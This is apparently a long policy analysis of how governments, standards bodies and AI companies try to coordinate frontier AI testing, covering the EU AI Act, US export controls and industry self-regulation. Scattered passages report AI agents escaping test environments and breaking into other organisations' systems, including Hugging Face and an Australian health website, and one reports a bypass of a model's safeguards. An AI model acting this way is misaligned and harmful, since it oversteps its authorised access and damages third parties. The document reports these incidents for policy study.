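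Kristina Fort points out two further drawbacks in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Committees typically revise a standard only every five years, though they can start sooner. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards because they depend on the income, whereas the Network's guidance is free. The price matters little to a large AI company but may matter to a new institute in a poor country.

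The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes AI standards. Fort considers ISO and IEC more promising because critics have accused the ITU of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals, and several large American companies have left it.

### The September call and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement that went well beyond measurement. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc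 (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The leaders called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

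States in a prisoner's dilemma need verification and a body to convene them, so the leaders had identified the right problem. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Its most demanding request is addressed to companies, and the two countries that lead in AI did not sign. The signatories gave up little by asking for mandatory tests that would mostly apply to other countries' developers.

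On 9 November, nine governments and nine AI developers endorsed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The developers were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

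The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The framework is to focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests. They did not specify the format or set a date, but they committed directly to the kind of common report the Network's members have been discussing. The declaration names the Network as a body that can help make results comparable.

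The commitments on testing itself are weaker. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. All signatories promised to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires nothing in countries without such standards. Developers did commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. On incidents, the signatories saw value in common categories and timely reports, but agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism.

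BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that Google and Meta did not sign the declaration and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. No great power in Drezner's sense signed, although Finland, France and the Netherlands, which signed, belong to the EU. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for this because they extend some of the commitments to models from the United States, whose government did not sign.

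Eight of the Network's ten members have signed the September call or the Paris Declaration. Five signed the call and four signed the declaration, with Canada signing both. The United States and South Korea have signed neither, but both belong to the group that agreed on the July guidance, so technical work has included governments that have not signed the political statements.

### The UN, the G7 and the G20

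France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also wanted systems that would let states evaluate and verify frontier models.

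Whether a narrow ban works depends on that second proposal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a narrow agreement that nearly every country has joined, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. France wanted an international framework. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council to focus on sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Both the United States and Russia can veto a binding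 Security Council resolution, so a UN testing regime looks unlikely. But even the American position allows the kind of exchange the Network already practises.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. A commentary on it from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that governments have become good at writing principles but are much slower at building the institutions to apply them. It recommends working on incident reports and shared evaluation methods without waiting for political agreement. This is good advice for coordination problems, but it offers little help where a government benefits from testing less than it promised.

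The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. The questionnaire makes it easier to compare what companies say about their testing, though companies don't have to run the same tests.

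The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, the great powers that Drezner's theory requires. Britain takes over its presidency from the United States in December 2026. On 22 September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that in the same speech he cited the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups set principles that each country then implemented.

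The comparison leaves out the published reviews that helped the financial rules work. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, wrote rules on how much capital banks must hold. These rules were not legally binding, but from 2012 the committee reviewed each member's national rules and published where they fell short. A G20 agreement on AI testing would need similar reviews, and the Network has not reviewed its members in this way.

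Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026) lists control, transparency, independent verification and wider benefits among the principles for what Burnham calls a compact. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact would take and that Britain will probably begin with private talks instead of making a major move when it takes over in Miami. The compact would need American and Chinese approval. A person familiar with the discussions suggested a "coalition of the willing", which would be easier to form but would lose the G20's main advantage if either country stayed out.

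### The United States and China

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, particularly wanted to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. That goal is a natural starting point, because neither government gains if terrorists obtain such a model.

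In September the two leaders met in Washington, agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Setting up an incident channel is close to a coordination problem, since both governments want to avoid mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But each has a reason to keep quiet about its own failures, and neither can easily check what the other has left out.

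Trump set limits on the cooperation at the same time. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries prefer testing for a month everywhere to testing for a day everywhere, but a country that expects to win a race may not have that preference. If Northland got 3 when both tested for a day and only 2 when both tested for a month, it would not want the agreement, however good the inspections were.

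Testing came up more directly on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Network uses this kind of communication, but the US and China would be doing it as the two governments least likely to belong to the same network.

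Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for coordination against AI safety risks. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough. The exchange on testing is still only an American expectation, with no published method, timetable or list of participants. The two leaders plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

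Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent, who supports the talks, also described Chinese models as dangerous and called America's lead the best defence against them. The two countries can still exchange advice on how to test in these conditions, but they are much less likely to let inspectors into each other's laboratories, which a binding promise on testing might require.

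### How an early forecast has fared

In 2024, before the Network's first meeting, Fort tried to work out which countries should write which standards. The proposal compared three groups by how quickly they could act, how widely other countries would accept their work and how much expertise they had. Fort expected the groups to work in parallel, with safety institutes taking part in each.

| Group | Standards that Fort thought would suit it | Results by December 2026 |
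|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten mostly rich democracies that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | Testing and measurement, including safety thresholds | The Network's guidance on automated tests, without thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Management processes, such as plans for responding to incidents | An agreement to set up an incident channel |
| The members of ISO/IEC's AI committee | Vocabulary and ways for systems to work together | Unfinished documents on testing generative AI |

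Fort's forecast for the United States and China has held up best. Fort suggested incident plans because they could build trust and each country could adopt them without accepting the other's values. Fort also foresaw that China might be reluctant to join a forum full of American allies, so the two countries might have to work with each other outside it. However, Fort expected safety institutes to do much of the work, but political leaders have conducted the talks, with the treasury secretary in a prominent role.

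Fort's forecast was too optimistic about like-minded countries. Fort thought they could agree on common safety thresholds because they had similar values. The Network's membership is close to Fort's first group, without Germany and Italy as separate members and with Kenya added. Its members have not agreed on such thresholds, and the American institute now has different aims from the one Fort wrote about. Fort also warned that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to write standards, but the Network chose a narrower task.

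Though small, the Network took 20 months from its founding to publish its first guidance, about as long as one of ISO's quicker standards takes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Network also had to organise itself and ran three joint exercises in that time. Its members finished the guidance only about seven months after the San Diego meeting.

Fort assigned testing to the small group and vocabulary to ISO, and suggested that the group could later submit its standards to ISO. But ISO now works on testing too. Singapore, a member of both, didn't wait for the group to submit its standards, and work on its ISO proposal began ten months before the Network finished its guidance.

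### Does wider membership mean weaker content?

Fort's proposal rests partly on the common belief that a small group can agree on more than a large one. Suppose four countries would accept mandatory testing of up to 30, 20, 10 and 1 days respectively. A single rule that all four accept can't require more than one day, but the two strictest could agree on 20 days by themselves. For this reason, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group can achieve more by starting with its most committed members and admitting others later.

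In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) showed that the argument for a trade-off between breadth and depth depends on every country having to adopt the same policy. If the four countries can promise 30, 20, 10 and 1 days in one agreement, including the country that promises 1 day doesn't weaken the other promises. This favours compatible standards over identical ones when a group is large.

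The texts of 2026 do not show a simple trade-off between the size of a group and how much it agrees on. More than twice as many governments backed the September call as the Paris Declaration, yet the call asked for mandatory testing, which the Paris signatories did not promise. The United States and China, though only two countries, have announced less about testing than the Network's ten members. The ISO/IEC committee is larger than any of these groups, yet its draft on testing generative AI is meant to cover red-teaming and the interpretation of results, both of which the Network left out.

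These cases are few, and the texts have different purposes. A call for others to act is easier to write than a promise to act, and an unfinished ISO draft may lose its more demanding parts before publication. But the cases suggest that how strong a text is depends less on how many sign it than on who would bear the burden. Developers that would have to submit to independent evaluation helped launch the Paris Declaration, and its wording on such evaluation is cautious. Most of the leaders who signed the September call had no leading developer in their own countries that might object.

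Britain could apply Gilligan's point to the G20 compact. All members could adopt the same report format, which would largely enforce itself, and each could set its own minimum period of testing. Institutes from other countries could then check whether each had kept its word. If one country promised one day of testing and another promised 30, the first would not lower the other's minimum, but its companies would still reach the market first. The stricter country could respond, without the other's agreement, by banning the sale in its own market of any model tested for less than 30 days.

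## How one jurisdiction's rules spread to others

If Northland banned the sale of any model tested for less than 30 days, developers in Southland would have to test for at least 30 days or give up their customers in Northland, whatever Southland's government thought. People often call this "imposition", and they use the same word for two other kinds of pressure.

### Compulsion, market access and convenience

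Imposition, in the strict sense, means that an outside political power makes a government adopt a rule, as the World Bank did when it required borrowers to write environmental plans. There is no clear example in AI testing so far.

The EU AI Act is a market-access rule, so it binds companies but not foreign governments. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Act's enforcement powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. OpenAI therefore has to meet European duties to keep its European customers, even though the Act doesn't change American law.

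The third kind of pressure comes from costs. A company that has to follow a strict rule in one market may follow it everywhere, because two versions of its product would cost more. *The Brussels Effect*, by the law professor Anu Bradford (2012), described how EU rules spread abroad this way without treaties or other states' cooperation. Bradford calls the change in companies' behaviour the de facto effect, and the copying of EU rules into foreign law the de jure effect. Foreign governments sometimes copy the rules because local companies that already comply lobby for it. Only the de jure effect would show up in Holzinger and Knill's measures of convergence, which compare governments' policies.

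### Bradford's five conditions

In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says the effect requires five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, the political will to write strict rules, regulatory targets that can't easily leave, and a product that companies can't easily divide between markets.

The EU meets the first condition. It is one of the largest and wealthiest consumer markets, and most leading American developers have stayed in it. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, though the AI Act still binds it.

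The regulator's capacity is more doubtful. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that the unit supervising the riskiest general-purpose models is small, and that very few outside experts are qualified to test them. A report Christoph cites recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Staffing matters because, as Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, companies that expect no enforcement can ignore a rule even inside the EU, which leaves it with no effect to spread (Anderljung later helped to write the Code).

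The EU's rules are stricter than American federal policy in that they require developers of the most capable models to test them. However, the Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that followed the Code worldwide would therefore apply the EU's procedure but set its own risk limits.

Bradford's fourth condition distinguishes consumers, who mostly stay where they are, from capital, which can move to wherever the rules are lighter. A developer can't escape the Act by moving its headquarters, because its European customers won't move with it. Testing can move much more easily, since a company can build and test a model in California and bring it to Europe only when it is finished.

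### Can a developer make a separate version for Europe?

Bradford thinks the fifth condition best explains why some rules spread and others don't. Sometimes the law prevents a company from dividing its conduct by country. Two companies can't complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another, for example. Sometimes the technology prevents it, and sometimes making two versions is possible but too expensive.

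In a simplified form of Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, a company sells its EU version everywhere if D > L + V. D is the cost of maintaining a second version, L is the revenue lost abroad because customers there like the EU version less, and V is the extra cost of running the EU version abroad. The table applies the inequality to two imaginary rules, with costs in millions of euros a year.

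| Imaginary EU rule | L | V | D | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove certain virus research from the training data | 50 | 0 | 500 | One model everywhere |
| Filter out risky questions about viruses | 50 | 10 | 5 | Filter only in the EU |

The first rule would cause what Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking, where the two versions differ from the start of development, so the company would have to train its model twice. The second rule affects only a filter around the finished model, which the company can switch off by region. Many common safeguards, including monitoring users' requests and limiting who gets access, resemble the filter. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether the final law would require early forking.

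A test result is easier to reuse than a safeguard. Once a developer has measured a model's hacking ability for the EU, it can use the result elsewhere without repeating the test, as long as it releases the same version of the model there. If the European version has a filter that the American version lacks, testing the European safeguards reveals little about the American ones.

Using one test for all markets doesn't necessarily protect them equally, either. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model reaches the EU market, and suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer could sell the model in the United States for a month while it finished the European tests. American regulators could eventually read the same report, but too late to prevent harm in that first month.

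Developers can keep a model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta refused to license its image-processing Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based there. Open-weight models are harder to restrict by region, because users can copy them across borders. The South African news site TechCentral notes that they are also harder to regulate after release, since no authority can recall them.

### What the EU requires of a test

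The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the assessment in stages. A developer first lists the severe risks its model could pose, which must include the four that the Code names. It then writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The developer then compares the results with its own risk tiers, at least one of which must be above anything the model has reached. It has to leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It reports this to the AI Office, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

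The Code requires the tests to have three qualities. Internal validity means a result is as accurate as science allows within the test setting. Large samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data help achieve this. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

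In AISI's Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router reduced internal validity because it was a flaw within the test. The lack of human defenders reduced external validity.

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, had already proposed these three qualities for EU evaluations, along with a fourth, portability. The Code's definition of a rigorous test omits portability, though it would matter a great deal to a foreign institute that wanted to run the same test on its own equipment.

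The elicitation rule requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. The rule requiring developers to bring in outside evaluators has more exceptions. It doesn't apply if the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. Christoph thinks there are few qualified evaluators, so developers may be able to use the second exception often. They would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

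Signing the Code has practical benefits, even though following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the AI Act. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests for information.

### The Commission's powers and first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, and the European Commission's *Article 92* text lets the AI Office evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or the office needs to investigate a severe risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Article 93* text also lets it request safeguards or have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

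A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer can still start selling a model without waiting for the Commission to test it, because none of these powers amounts to a licensing system.

The first cases concern hacking tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, as the companies disclosed in the summer. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission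 confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, and it has not imposed a penalty.

The AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers think it doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. If the courts accept this reading, EU law will give a developer in California a reason to secure its test environments long before it sells the model in Europe.

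### The American levers

The US federal government has a much weaker testing rule. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing hacking ability by the August deadline. Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills before it, so binding duties come from states such as Illinois, which requires outside evaluation.

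In June 2026, however, a US government order led to two models being withdrawn worldwide in one evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order, received on 12 June, that required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer.

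Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying with a US government order. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises other developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

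The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded that the method had uncovered only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the government had not explained the security concern in its letter. Before launch, the US government, AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly. Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem.

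On 26 June the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, concludes that the episode exposed the lack of a consistent American framework for AI.

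It also complicates Bradford's fifth condition. On the first evening, Anthropic had no reliable way to separate Americans from foreigners, so a rule about foreigners affected everyone. Two weeks later, it could supply the model only to chosen American organisations. Whether a company can divide a model between countries may depend on how much time it has to prepare.

Shared testing did not lead to a shared decision. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but British customers lost the model because of an American judgement about risk. Anthropic could not have known which result would lead to a suspension, because no one had published a threshold.

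### Australia's plan, and where the rules collide

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies would have to meet safety rules to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework, and adapt when standards change. A new regulator would enforce the duties with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute.

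The government has not published a bill or a start date, or decided which companies count as frontier developers. It announced the plan the same day it released a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The review recommended considering mandatory deadlines for reporting such incidents.

| | EU | US federal government | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
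| Testing | Required before the most capable models go on sale | Voluntary, for hacking ability | Independent evaluation, details undecided |
| Outside evaluators | Normally required under the Code | Government testers, by agreement | Required |
| Acceptable risk | Each developer sets and justifies its own tiers | No binding limit | Undecided |
| Ways to stop a model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Export controls | Undecided |

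Australia's duties closely match the EU Code, so a developer could probably use much of the same paperwork for both. The similarity looks like a de jure Brussels effect, but there is little evidence that it is one. Piper Alderman traces each duty to advice from an Australian parliamentary committee. The committee may have drawn on the Code, or it may have reached similar conclusions in response to similar incidents.

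Most differences between the rules are inconvenient but manageable. A developer with several deadlines for reporting an incident can meet them all by meeting the shortest. If one country requires outside evaluation and another doesn't, the developer can have the evaluation done and use the report in both.

American export controls can conflict with EU rules in ways that a developer can't resolve through extra effort. The EU Code requires developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Many of these evaluators will be European, and giving them access would break American law under an order like the one in June. The developer could then obey both sets of rules only by withdrawing the model from Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung assume, for simplicity, that any product that complies with EU law also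 complies with every other country's law. They acknowledge that incompatible foreign rules would weaken the Brussels effect.

### A combined market for middle powers

Few countries acting alone could put much pressure on a frontier developer. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers act together. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on common safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and prepare a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

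Several small markets would need common requirements to make compliance worthwhile for a developer. Suppose that meeting one country's requirements costs a developer €200 million, mostly through delay, and that the developer makes €50 million in profit in each of six countries. Complying for any one country alone would lose money. If all six accept the same test, the developer can spend €200 million to keep €300 million in profit, so it complies. If each requires a separate process, the total cost is €1.2 billion and the developer leaves all six.

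Middle powers would therefore need compatible tests before their combined market gave them any influence. They would also have to stay united. If three of the six began admitting untested models, the other three would offer only €150 million, and the developer would do better to leave those three markets.

The United States might retaliate. Bloomberg notes that the planned EU investigations could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A coalition would be harder to punish than one country, but Washington could offer exemptions to members that left. Japan and South Korea, which rely on the United States for defence, would find such an offer hard to refuse.

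Members could also lose access to the best models if a developer or the US government withheld them. TechCentral quotes the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warning that export control has become "a standing policy tool" against any AI company. Countries that use frontier models but don't build them have little protection against such controls. Open-weight models would reduce the loss, since they trail the leading closed models by only a few months. But replacing a tested closed model with an untested open one would make a country less safe.

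Testing capacity is the weakness that LaForge and Orr address most directly. If even the EU's AI Office is short of staff, most middle powers could not check a developer's evidence on their own. A shared institute would need fewer experts than a dozen national ones, but it would still need early access to closed models. Its members' combined market could help it get that access. Developers would probably rather be required to let the institute test a model for a month than face a limit on what they may sell, because the testing would cost them less.

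### Can pressure change values?

The evidence so far suggests that pressure from one jurisdiction spreads documents and procedures more effectively than it produces agreement about acceptable risk. In the EU's case, this is partly by design. A developer that follows the Code everywhere will use its risk assessments and test methods in other countries, but the Code sets no European limit on risk for the developer to apply there.

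The Network's July guidance mentions the Code's three demands on tests in a footnote but sets no thresholds. The footnote is weaker evidence of pressure than it looks, because the EU belongs to the Network and the demands could have spread through ordinary discussion.

Companies' compliance is not good evidence of shared values. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises Bradford for treating compliance as a sign that European values deserve to prevail worldwide. Bradford explains compliance mainly by profit, but also argues that technology companies want the public to associate them with the values in EU rules. A company that wants a good reputation could adopt the same test as one that only wants to save money.

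Governments that copy an EU rule may lack the means or the will to apply it as the EU does. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who warn that European rules may fit badly in developing countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. A government could adopt the Code's wording and still have nobody able to judge whether a developer's risk tiers were reasonable.

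Privacy law is the best evidence on the other side. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study that found 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to delete their data and to move it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules. Once companies comply everywhere, they have less reason to oppose a similar law at home, and people who have used a right for several years may come to expect it. Pressure on AI companies might gradually change attitudes to testing in the same way.

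The comparison has limits because a right to delete data means much the same thing in every country, whereas two countries can require identical tests and still disagree about whether a score of 64 is safe. In 2021 Bradford expected other jurisdictions to move towards accepting the need for regulation. Australia's plan fits that prediction better than American federal policy does.

A regulator can also spread its decision through pressure, without persuading anyone. If the Commission forced a developer to remove a dangerous ability, and a separate version for other markets required another training run, everyone would get the safer model. Europe's view of acceptable risk would apply in countries that had never agreed to it, much as Washington's did in June. But if a filter were enough to satisfy the Commission, the developer could leave it off wherever it wasn't required.

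## What companies can agree among themselves

A developer has little reason to keep a European safeguard in place outside Europe if its competitors don't. The leading developers could solve this problem themselves by promising one another to run the same tests and respond to the results in the same way.

### Few companies and no treaty

Companies could agree on a uniform test through self-regulation faster than governments could. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they employ many of the people who know how to test them. They don't need a treaty, and they can give a shared tester the early access to their models that most countries' institutes lack.

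On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a common testing body. By 15 September OpenAI was working on one with Anthropic and Google, and the three hoped to launch it by early 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Network and ISO both work more slowly, though setting up an organisation is easier than agreeing on a test.

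Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, promised to help make independent, standardised evaluations possible. The Forum has since published advice such as its threshold for biological risk. Yet in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

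Three years was long enough to write a common rule, so the obstacle is more likely what companies would lose by obeying one. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Each company would prefer to carry on while its competitors pause, just as Northland would prefer to test for a day while Southland tests for a month.

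### Similar frameworks, different thresholds

The leading developers' safety frameworks have much the same structure. This structure resembles that of ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management that applies to any organisation and any kind of risk.

| Step in ISO 31000 | OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria for judging risks | "High" and "Critical" levels | "Critical" and "Tracked" Capability Levels |
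| Identify risks | Attacks on well-defended systems | A systematic search for risks |
| Analyse them | Hacking tests and planted targets | Tests of the model's abilities |
| Decide whether they are acceptable | Leaders judge the evidence and safeguards | An explicit decision on acceptability |
| Reduce them | Tighter security and a limited release | Safeguards, some before a model reaches a Critical level |

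Google DeepMind (2025) added the Tracked levels in April 2026 to spot less extreme risks sooner. Both companies use the word "Critical", but each defines it separately, so a model could be Critical at one and not the other.

In judging risk, Cohere (2025), a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, puts more weight on how a customer deploys a model, who has access to it and which data it can reach. The same score on a hacking test could therefore lead OpenAI to delay a release, Google to start tracking the danger and Cohere to ask what the customer plans to connect the model to.

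If every company adopted ISO 31000, outsiders could compare their procedures more easily, but the companies' thresholds could still differ as much as they do now. Under the standard, each organisation decides for itself how much risk to take. The frameworks are more specific about which abilities are dangerous, but each company can rewrite its own. A threshold that no company could change by itself would have to come from a joint body or a government.

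### Hassabis's plan for a self-regulator

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a joint body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers in the United States. The US government would oversee the new body, and AI companies would pay most of its costs.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain levels would count as "frontier-class", whether American or foreign, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Developers would voluntarily hand over frontier-class models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for agents that deceive people or try to bypass safeguards. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests.

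Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every three months, whereas even a quick ISO standard takes 18 months. The body would first consult developers about the tests and later write secret ones of its own, so that companies could not train for them. Once the procedure had proved reliable, no one could deploy a model in the US market until it had passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

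If testers took the four weeks that the EU's Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations, a 30-day window would leave them two days to interpret the results and get the developer to fix any problems. The phrase "up to 30 days" also lets a developer hand over its model later, which would give testers even less time.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. xAI's support was notable because it was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all want outside testing before release and an American-led body with international reach.

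Amodei and Hassabis disagree about who should have the final say. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis prefers a private body that answers to the US government and has a mostly independent board of experts.

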